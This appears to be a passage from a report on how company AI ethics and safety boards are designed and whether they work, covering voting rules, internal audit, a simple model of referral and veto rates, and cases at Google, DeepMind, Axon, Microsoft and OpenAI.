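The directors can choose the first members themselves or set up a committee to do it. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee, because the choice takes time and expertise and a bad one can destroy the board, as happened at Google in 2019. They think the board will be more independent if it then chooses its own new members. Otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction through its appointments. However, members may keep choosing people who agree with them, a risk that Schuett and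 colleagues do not discuss.

In their view, removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and a member's decisions should never be the reason. Reappointment needs the same care. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be reappointed twice. If management controlled reappointment, it could get rid of a difficult member by waiting for their term to end. A single longer term would prevent this.

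The boards listed in the paper had between 7 and 22 members, and the paper recommends adding members as the caseload grows. Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board reviewing the clinic assistant would also need someone who has worked in a clinic. Executives are more likely to listen to senior people, which is especially useful on an advisory board, but senior people are hard to recruit and have little time.

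A board's capacity depends more on its members' time than on its size. Ten members who each give two hours a week have about 1,000 hours a year. If each launch requires five members to spend ten hours each reading the test results and questioning the team, the board can review 20 launches a year. A board that meets twice a year, as Axon's did, can discuss policy and a few products but can't handle launch reviews.

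Schuett and colleagues say that full-time members need proper pay, while covering expenses may be enough for a board that meets occasionally. For employees, promotion matters more than fees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision must not depend on that decision being approved. An engineer on the board would therefore need someone outside the product group to assess her work.

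### How it decides

Rules about voting and meetings can decide cases. On a ten-member board, a decision needs six votes if the rule is a majority of all members, but only four if the rule is a majority of those present and seven attend. If the required majority or attendance is too high, the board may be unable to decide anything. If only the company can call a meeting, the board can't respond to an emergency that the company would rather ignore.

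The default outcome when members can't agree matters even more. Suppose a nine-member board needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to act. Four members can block a launch if it needs the board's approval, but four can also let it through if it goes ahead unless the board objects. The charter should therefore specify both the default and the number of votes needed to change it.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a simple majority for lower-risk, reversible decisions and a larger majority for decisions that may be irreversible. The proposal is for a government-backed project whose board would get its authority from Congress, but a company could use the same rule. A simple majority should be enough to approve the clinic assistant, because the company can switch it off. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, should require a larger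 majority, because anyone can copy them and the company can't get them back.

The same proposal would let any member of staff who fears an imminent and extreme risk trigger a pause. Extending the pause would require increasingly senior approval, so one worried engineer could not hold up the project for long alone. For product launches, the company would probably want to require more than worry, such as a test result that breaches a limit set in advance.

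If the board's decisions are binding, the company must decide whether anyone can override them. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the directors do so if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record of each important decision before anyone acts on it, naming who challenged it, who decided, and anyone who overrode a warning. They would keep the challengers' names out of the public summary so that junior staff can object safely.

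Telling directors about a decision is a much weaker check than requiring their approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework decided on certain deployments, then shared the decision with the directors before going ahead. Directors who object at that point have to reverse a decision rather than withhold consent, and they may have little time to do it.

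An advisory board still has some leverage. Its members can publish their objections or resign, and employees or shareholders may then put pressure on the company. But members can speak out only if their contracts allow it. If a confidentiality agreement covered the board's advice, they could do little more than resign without explaining why.

Even a formal veto may fail when someone first tries to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies to show that they have used a stop or tested it under independent observation, or to admit that they have done neither. A company could run a test by having the board object to a launch, then checking whether the engineers receive the order and the release halts. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, since a board that persuades teams early will rarely need to stop them.

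### Money, information and time

Boards' budgets range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. When Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta's Oversight Board had about $20 million a year, which Meta had committed several years in advance. The researchers favour this kind of indirect funding because a company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage. An internal board usually needs less money, but it still needs staff and a budget for tests that the product team has not offered to run.

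Information is harder to get. Managers may leave out an awkward result, send it late or bury it in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. Board members can ask for documents and build relationships with a few employees they trust, though this takes time. Schuett and colleagues advise combining sources, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. Direct access to the test logs would make the board less dependent on either.

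The board can also hire a law firm, an auditor or academics to attack the system. This is worth paying for if the board asks a question that the company has avoided, but it is expensive and teaches the board very little if the company has already commissioned the same test from the same people.

A launch date can make all these rights useless. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish how long each new generation of system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Companies would also state in advance which checks must be complete before the next important step. They concede that companies will try to manipulate these figures and that a long review can still be a bad one. A product board could use a simpler version in which its review period starts when it receives the complete test results. If the engineers finished a week late, the launch would move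 back a week and the reviewers would still have their full review period.

### Three lines of defence and internal audit

An ethics or safety board works alongside product managers, lawyers and auditors, and a case can go unhandled if each group leaves it to another. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model from finance and other industries that gives each group a role in managing risk. The first line is the people who build the product and are responsible for its risks. For the clinic assistant, these are the applied team and its managers, up to a single senior executive. The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance who help the first line and challenge its work. The third is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the other two and reports to the directors.

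Schuett suggests that an ethics board could take on some of the third line's work if it is independent of management. This role would suit a board that reviews the company's procedures. A board that approves individual launches is part of those procedures, so someone else should audit it.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. Its critics say that people in the first line earn more by taking risks, that the second line often lacks the skill or independence to challenge them, and that each group may assume another has dealt with a problem. They also say that the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it, a difficulty reviewers also have with applied teams.

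The evidence for internal audit on its own is slightly better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey was small and measured perceptions, so it can't show that the audits prevented any harm.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for applying internal audit to advanced AI. A chief risk officer can report how large a risk is, while the head of audit can tell the directors how far to trust that report. In the clinic case, an auditor might ask whether the team tested enough urgent messages, when the manager referred the product to the board and what happened to its objections. Auditors can also take reports from whistleblowers.

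Schuett accepts that audits can delay a release by weeks or months, that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Outside checks can partly make up for management's influence, but they don't solve the shortage of qualified people, since outside auditors recruit from the same small group.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, so that the most sensitive material need not leave the company. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the company's governance (including release decisions and overrides). Governance audits are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, but they can miss what happens in practice. In 2017, for example, the credit agency Equifax had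 documented risk registers and procedures but failed to patch known weaknesses that attackers then exploited.

According to the paper, an annual audit is adequate for most governance questions, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. It therefore recommends that ambitious companies run shorter, unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks. A launch that went ahead without the required approval would be a good reason to start one.

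### Referral, recognition and authority

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these choices combine. A company launches 40 products a year, and 4 are seriously unsafe. Teams refer half of the unsafe ones to the board, the board recognises 70% of those, and management follows half of its objections. The expected number of unsafe launches stopped each year is

4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7

To compare the downsides, assume that the board wrongly objects to 10% of the safe launches it sees. When teams choose what to refer, they send it a quarter of the 36 safe launches, or nine. Management follows half of an advisory board's objections, whether they are right or wrong.

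| Design | Launches reviewed | Unsafe launches stopped | Safe launches delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams choose what to refer, advisory | 11 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Teams choose what to refer, binding | 11 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Every launch referred, advisory | 40 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Every launch referred, binding | 40 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Making the board's objections binding doubles the number of unsafe launches stopped, and so does referring every launch to the board. Doing both quadruples the number but delays 3.6 safe launches. If the company can make only one change, binding objections are the better choice in this example, because they require 11 reviews instead of 40 and delay half as many safe launches. The difference in delays depends on the teams being better than chance at choosing what to refer. If they referred half of the safe launches, as they do with the unsafe ones, either change alone would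 delay 1.8 safe launches.

Because the model multiplies the three rates, better reviewers help most when the other two rates are high. Raising recognition from 70% to 90% stops 0.2 more unsafe launches a year under the weakest design and 0.8 more under the strongest. A company that hires excellent experts for an advisory board but leaves referral to product managers will waste much of the experts' skill.

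The model's biggest weakness is the assumption that people don't change their behaviour when the rules change. Once the board can block a launch, a product manager has more reason to keep cases away from it. If teams start referring a quarter of the unsafe launches instead of half, a binding board stops 0.7 a year, the same number as the advisory board did. Universal referral prevents teams from withholding cases, but they can still write vaguer reports or avoid tests that might go badly. If this cuts recognition from 70% to 35%, the strongest design stops 1.4 unsafe launches a year instead of 2.8. Independent audits and access to the logs therefore matter more for a powerful board than for a weak one.

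The extra cases also take time. The ten-member board with 1,000 hours a year could spend about 90 hours on each of 11 launches but only 25 on each of 40, half the time a thorough review needed in the earlier example. The launches that teams didn't refer may also be harder to judge, since some contain faults that nobody has noticed. A quick check of every launch, followed by a full review of the doubtful ones, would reduce the workload but might miss those faults.

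Other omissions make a strict board look worse than it is. The model leaves out the faults that teams fix early because they expect a review. It allows only a stop or a launch, although a board can also attach conditions, such as a warning label or a smaller release. It also counts every case equally, although a week's delay to a safe product may do far less harm than one unsafe release.

With only four unsafe launches a year, the results are hard to judge. If the launches are independent, the weakest design has a 46% chance of stopping none of them in a given year, while the strongest has a chance below 1%. The company can therefore learn little about an advisory board from a year without a stop. It would learn more by estimating each rate separately. It could audit a sample of launches that teams did not refer, give the board old cases with known faults to see how many it recognises, and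 count how often management follows its objections.

### What the charter should settle

The charter is the document that sets out the board's powers and duties. Before the board takes its first case, the charter should settle:

- whose harm counts, including people who never chose to use the product
- which launches must go to the board, whether these include internal deployment and new versions of an underlying model, and who checks the launches that don't go to it
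- which logs, test versions and employees members can reach without the product manager's permission
- how long a review lasts and what the team must hand over before it starts
- whether a launch waits for approval or goes ahead unless the board objects, and how many votes either outcome needs
- who can call an urgent meeting or pause a launch until the board meets
- who can override a decision, by what majority, and where they must record their names and reasons
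- who appoints, reappoints and removes members, and who decides the pay and promotion of those who are employees
- who sets the budget and for how many years
- how staff can report a concern in confidence, and who protects them afterwards
- what the board publishes, and what members may say in public if they disagree or resign
- who can change the charter or close the board, and how much notice they must give
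- which figures the company will record, and when it will first rehearse a stop

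## What happened to boards that could only advise?

In June 2022 nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned and published their objections to a planned product. Axon paused work on the product, then replaced the board with a council led by one of its executives. Google closed an advisory council within days of announcing it, and OpenAI kept working on a feature that all its advisers opposed. But Axon had followed its board's earlier advice on face recognition, and a senior Microsoft scientist said his company had lost significant sales because of ethical concerns.

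### Google's 2019 council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) said the council would consider the hardest problems arising under Google's AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members included a philosopher, a former diplomat, an expert in unmanned systems and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were due to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

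The council's only test was a dispute over its membership. Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April, Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal because of views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Almost a thousand people had signed it, including academics and people from other technology companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019).

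Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Even without the protest, the council would probably have had little effect on launches, because it would have met so few times and Google had not promised to respond to its advice.

### DeepMind's ethics board and the AlphaFold review

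When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent misuse of DeepMind's technology. The public learned of the agreement only through a leak. Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that the board existed and presented it as a sign that the company took ethics seriously. But The Guardian reported that three years after the purchase, DeepMind still would not name the members or confirm that they had ever met. Outsiders can't tell whether the board could do more than advise, or whether any decision ever tested its authority. Its members also lacked the leverage advisers usually have from being able to resign, since a resignation puts little pressure on a company if the public doesn't know who was on the board.

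DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure because their research was sensitive, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a structure used by nonprofits among their proposals. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh explained that such structures made no financial sense for Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still funding its losses. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

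DeepMind also had an internal review committee. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described it as meeting every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its members included researchers, engineers, ethicists, and security and policy specialists, according to The Next Web (2023).

DeepMind had to review, for example, whether to publish a database of protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system. The database could speed up the search for new drugs, but biological research can also help people do harm. TIME noted that researchers at another company had found their drug-discovery software could, with small changes, design toxic molecules such as the nerve agent VX. DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in bioethics and security before the release. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said their assessment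 was that "the benefits far outweigh any risks" and that DeepMind had made some adjustments.

This is a good example of early consultation, but the advice was to go ahead, so the case can't show whether the committee could have stopped a release that DeepMind wanted. It is also hard to separate the committee's contribution from the outside experts'.

### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon set up its board in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products" (Axon AI Ethics Board, *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board*, 2019). The board's 11 members then included technologists, lawyers and former police chiefs. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings. It promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launch and to explain how its algorithms worked and what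 data it had trained them on.

Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. About 40 organisations wrote to the new board, arguing that putting real-time face recognition on body cameras would be "categorically unethical" and that the board should give a central place to people from heavily policed communities.

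In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to use face recognition on body cameras, at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. Axon agreed. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, said the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

The advice was fairly easy to follow, because Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. The cameras' batteries also couldn't power continuous scanning for an officer's whole shift. But Axon did give up a feature that, as Smith later wrote, police agencies had wanted.

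The board thought it had the most influence when Axon consulted it before designing a product. Axon's staff spent much of the early meetings giving presentations, and members once learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it. After they complained, Axon began sending material in advance and planning meetings around its development schedule.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board, which by then had 12 members, that it planned to build a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. In *Axon's Project ION*, Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) described spending more than a year on the proposal. They focused on the use they found most persuasive, in which police face an armed person and might otherwise shoot. An ordinary Taser reaches only 25 feet, so an officer often can't use one safely in that situation.

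The members designed a trial with strict safeguards. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, a person would always decide whether to fire, and local legislators would have to approve the trial. In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against going ahead, even with these safeguards.

The four in favour pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the previous year, and thought a trial in a few cities could save lives. The majority took this seriously but doubted that the safeguards would hold. Police departments often fail to enforce their own rules, and officers rarely pay the damages themselves when someone sues successfully. A successful trial in well-run departments could also lead to sales to badly run ones.

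Less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never evaluated that use and had not yet given the company its reasons for the vote. Members learned of the plan shortly before the announcement. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

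Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned. The Associated Press counted eight resignations, but nine people signed the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Another press report, Henriquez's *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (2022), gives the board's size as 13.

Axon paused the project. In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said it was unfortunate that members had left "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". He was right that the board had not yet given its reasons, but Axon could have waited for them. Friedman pointed out that Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything to offer schools, so it had no need to hurry.

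Besides the resignations, Axon faced protests on social media, for which the digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked supporters. Outsiders can't tell which objections mattered most, but Axon had announced its plan despite the board's private vote, and it paused the plan within days of the public opposition.

### What Axon did next

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it. The council reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year. In September 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports had disappeared. Axon has since offered a report on the council's 2023 work, according to its *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

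Axon also remained interested in armed drones. In April 2023 it said it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon abandon Taser drones and complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice either. Axon replied that drones could replace guns in many police shootings. It told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale and still needed to do substantial work on the ethics.

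Axon kept to the board's advice on face recognition for more than three years after the board ended. In December 2025 it began testing the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada. Cameras worn by about 50 officers checked faces against watch lists of roughly 7,000 people, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The officers did not see the matches, which others would analyse later. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the trial as research, not a launch. He said the technology had become much more accurate and that Axon had drawn on insights from its new council.

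The old board wanted the technology to be more accurate overall and equally accurate across races. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle could still affect accuracy more for people with darker skin. A trial in which officers can't act on a match is a sensible way to measure that problem, but outsiders can judge the results only if Axon publishes them. Friedman called for Axon to disclose its evaluations.

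### The sales Microsoft declined

Eric Horvitz, then a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded the company's Aether Committee in 2016. Its job was to recommend policies and practices for responsible AI, and its members were Microsoft specialists in technology, ethics, law and policy, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website.

In April 2018 Horvitz told a conference that Microsoft had cut off significant sales over concerns about misuse and that "this committee has teeth", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (2018). CIO Dive described the rejected buyers as potential customers who would have violated Microsoft's human rights commitments.

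If Horvitz was right, Microsoft followed advice that cost it money, which is stronger evidence of influence than Axon's decision not to start a product. But Horvitz chaired the committee, and the reports of his speech did not identify the lost customers. Refusing a customer is also easier than canceling a product, because the company can still sell the product to others.

Aether had a more lasting effect in 2019, when it helped form the Office of Responsible AI, which now runs the Sensitive Uses reviews. An advisory committee can therefore have influence by helping to create a more powerful body.

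### OpenAI's well-being council and adult content

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight outside researchers and other experts in subjects such as mental health and child development. They would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of ChatGPT and the video app Sora, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Decisions would stay with the company, which had already written in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make".

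In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

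Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI continued working on adult mode. At one point, its age-detection system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access.

OpenAI later postponed the launch indefinitely but said adult mode was still coming. The council had been right to worry about age checks, but the delay isn't good evidence that the council influenced OpenAI, because the failed tests gave the company a reason to wait regardless of what its advisers thought.

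The council may have had more influence on less contentious features. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it had worked closely with council members and a network of doctors on a "trusted contact" feature for adult users. As with AlphaFold, the advisers were helping with something the company already wanted to do.

### Why companies followed some advice and not other advice

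Google's council and DeepMind's first board gave no advice that the public knows of. The table compares the other cases.

| Case | When the company consulted | Cost of following the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, face recognition | Before developing a product | A feature some police agencies wanted | Axon waited more than six years before a field trial |
| Microsoft, sales | Not public | Significant sales, according to Horvitz | Microsoft declined the sales |
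| DeepMind, AlphaFold database | Before release | Some adjustments | DeepMind released it |
| Axon, Taser drones | More than a year before the vote, but only just before announcing the school version | A project its chief executive supported | Axon announced the school version, then paused |
| OpenAI, adult mode | After its chief executive had announced it | A planned feature | OpenAI continued, then postponed the launch |

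A dispute over membership ended Google's council, but such disputes don't always end a board. Axon's board also began with a public protest and several refusals to join, yet it recruited more members and worked for four years. Its later members included a lawyer from EFF, one of the groups that had signed the protest letter. The choice of members may have affected how the board voted on drones, but it doesn't explain why Axon failed to consult the board about schools.

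Late consultation is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Axon sought advice on face recognition before it had a product to defend, while OpenAI's advisers were discussing a feature that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced on X. But Axon also consulted its board early about drones, and still went ahead with a version the board had not seen. In a book published in 2019, two years before the board began its review, Smith had imagined a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. In both of the clearest defeats, the advisers opposed an idea the chief executive had publicly supported. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that early consultation helps less when the person being advised has already decided.

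The boards' lack of power mattered too, though a veto might not have been enough. A binding vote on drones would have stopped the police trial that the members had evaluated, but it would have stopped the plan for schools only if Axon also had to bring new uses to the board before announcing them. Axon had promised to consult on risky products, but nobody could enforce the promise. At OpenAI, a veto would have blocked adult mode, because the council's members knew about it and agreed on their advice.

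Outside pressure helped close Google's council and stop Axon's drones. This pressure gives advisers influence that their formal role lacks, but they can resign to create it only once. The members who left Axon's board had valued learning early what the company was considering, and they lost that access when they resigned.

These comparisons rely on cases that became public, and quarrels are much easier to find than quiet influence. Former members of Axon's board credited it with persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, but they mentioned this mainly to explain what they were giving up. They also said, without giving details, that Axon had rejected their advice before. Their confidentiality agreements allowed them to discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not one that never reached production, so if the board talked Axon out of a dangerous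 idea early enough, its members could not tell anyone.

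## Has OpenAI's power to stop a release been used?

OpenAI's well-being council could object to adult mode but could not block it. The company's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can halt a release. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, but he did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. OpenAI's most public decisions to slow down came later that year, but there is no public evidence that the committee made them. An older body, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had a weaker record, because a model could reach users before the body had reviewed it.

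### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before OpenAI or Microsoft released them. In late 2022, before any such review, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that took some of its answers from an early version of GPT-4. The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

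OpenAI's independent directors hadn't known about the test either. According to The Wall Street Journal, one of them found out when an employee mentioned it in a hallway after a board meeting. The test was small and may have harmed nobody, but Microsoft could evidently give users access to the model without the required approval.

The other disputed review concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department thought the model did not need to go to the safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

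Murati testified in 2026 about what Altman had told her, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility. One of them, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. When Molo asked Altman whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman answered, "I do not think so", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

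David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's account was true. But any review body would face the same problem, since its veto cannot stop a model that the chief executive can declare exempt.

These episodes contributed to Altman's dismissal. The directors removed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and he returned five days later. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also mentioned resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, so the skipped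 reviews were only part of the reason.

A law firm's review for OpenAI, finished in March 2024, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. The two accounts are compatible, because directors can distrust what a chief executive tells them about a review without believing that a particular model is dangerous. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

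Toner and McCauley used the strongest power that directors have when they voted to fire Altman, and they lost their board seats as a result after he returned. Anyone who later joined a safety committee at OpenAI would have known that.

### A committee that first included Altman

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its first members were four directors, including Altman, and five employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards, which several of its own members were responsible for.

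After that review, OpenAI changed the membership so that it no longer included Altman or the employees. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.

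The new committee had authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could act if the other directors disagreed. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* described the authority as the committee's own.

The committee gets its information mainly from the company. Managers brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it meets people from the safety and security teams. In its first months, it reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that September.

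### The agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in October in return for commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, counted 20 of them.

Four of them bear directly on releases:

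- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' returns.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- The committee can require the corporation to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting the release of a model.
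- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend all meetings of the corporation's board.

Not For Private Gain's *November update* called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but the group still thought the restructuring went against the company's charitable mission.

Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. However, they made those powers harder to remove. In 2024, OpenAI's board granted the authority to delay releases and could have withdrawn it, but the company has since given two state attorneys general a written commitment to keep it.

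Kolter described the power as an ability to "request delays of model releases", which sounds milder than halting them. He would not say whether the committee had ever used it, because its proceedings were confidential.

The exact scope of the power is also confidential, because the committee's right to approve or refuse the corporation's actions rests on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The company has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Releasing a new model surely is one, and restarting an internal test after something goes wrong probably should be. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

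### From the test results to the committee

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it could give real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one.

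Suppose OpenAI's staff have trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. They run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for a closer look, perhaps by outside experts.

If the model is rated High, staff write a second report. It sets out how this release could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent each kind of harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

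The word "oversees" does not specify the most important detail, whether a launch waits for the committee or goes ahead unless the committee objects. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, six months before the agreements. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the framework does not reflect the committee's power to stop a deployment. Kolter has since referred in court to a "final review", so major releases probably do wait for the committee.

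OpenAI therefore has a level of review that Microsoft lacks for its own advanced models, where executives make the final decision. But OpenAI's directors depend on evidence that has passed through the staff who tested the model and the leaders on the advisory group. They can ask for more if they notice that something is missing.

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A clinic assistant that missed chest pain and adult mode would both fall far below that threshold. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's remit was much wider and included effects on users' mental health. The framework has no process for bringing a worried employee's test result about such harms to the committee.

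It also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other company. These conditions are sensible, but in a race OpenAI would find the overall risk hard to judge and would be tempted to underestimate it.

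In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules to satisfy the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Not For Private Gain called the new rules watered-down. They apply mainly to models that OpenAI releases to the public, and they lack the promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level. The group worries that OpenAI will keep the rules that carry legal penalties and let the stricter ones lapse. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its practices exceed the law. Important changes to the new rules go to the committee for oversight.

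### Kolter's testimony

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit and answered the question he had declined to answer six months earlier. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quoted. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

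The informal delays could matter more than the formal ones if they lead managers to run tests earlier next time. But a request for data can also delay a launch, for example by three days while a report is finished, without changing the product.

Kolter also testified that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He had an interest in saying so because he chairs the committee whose work was in question, but he was under oath.

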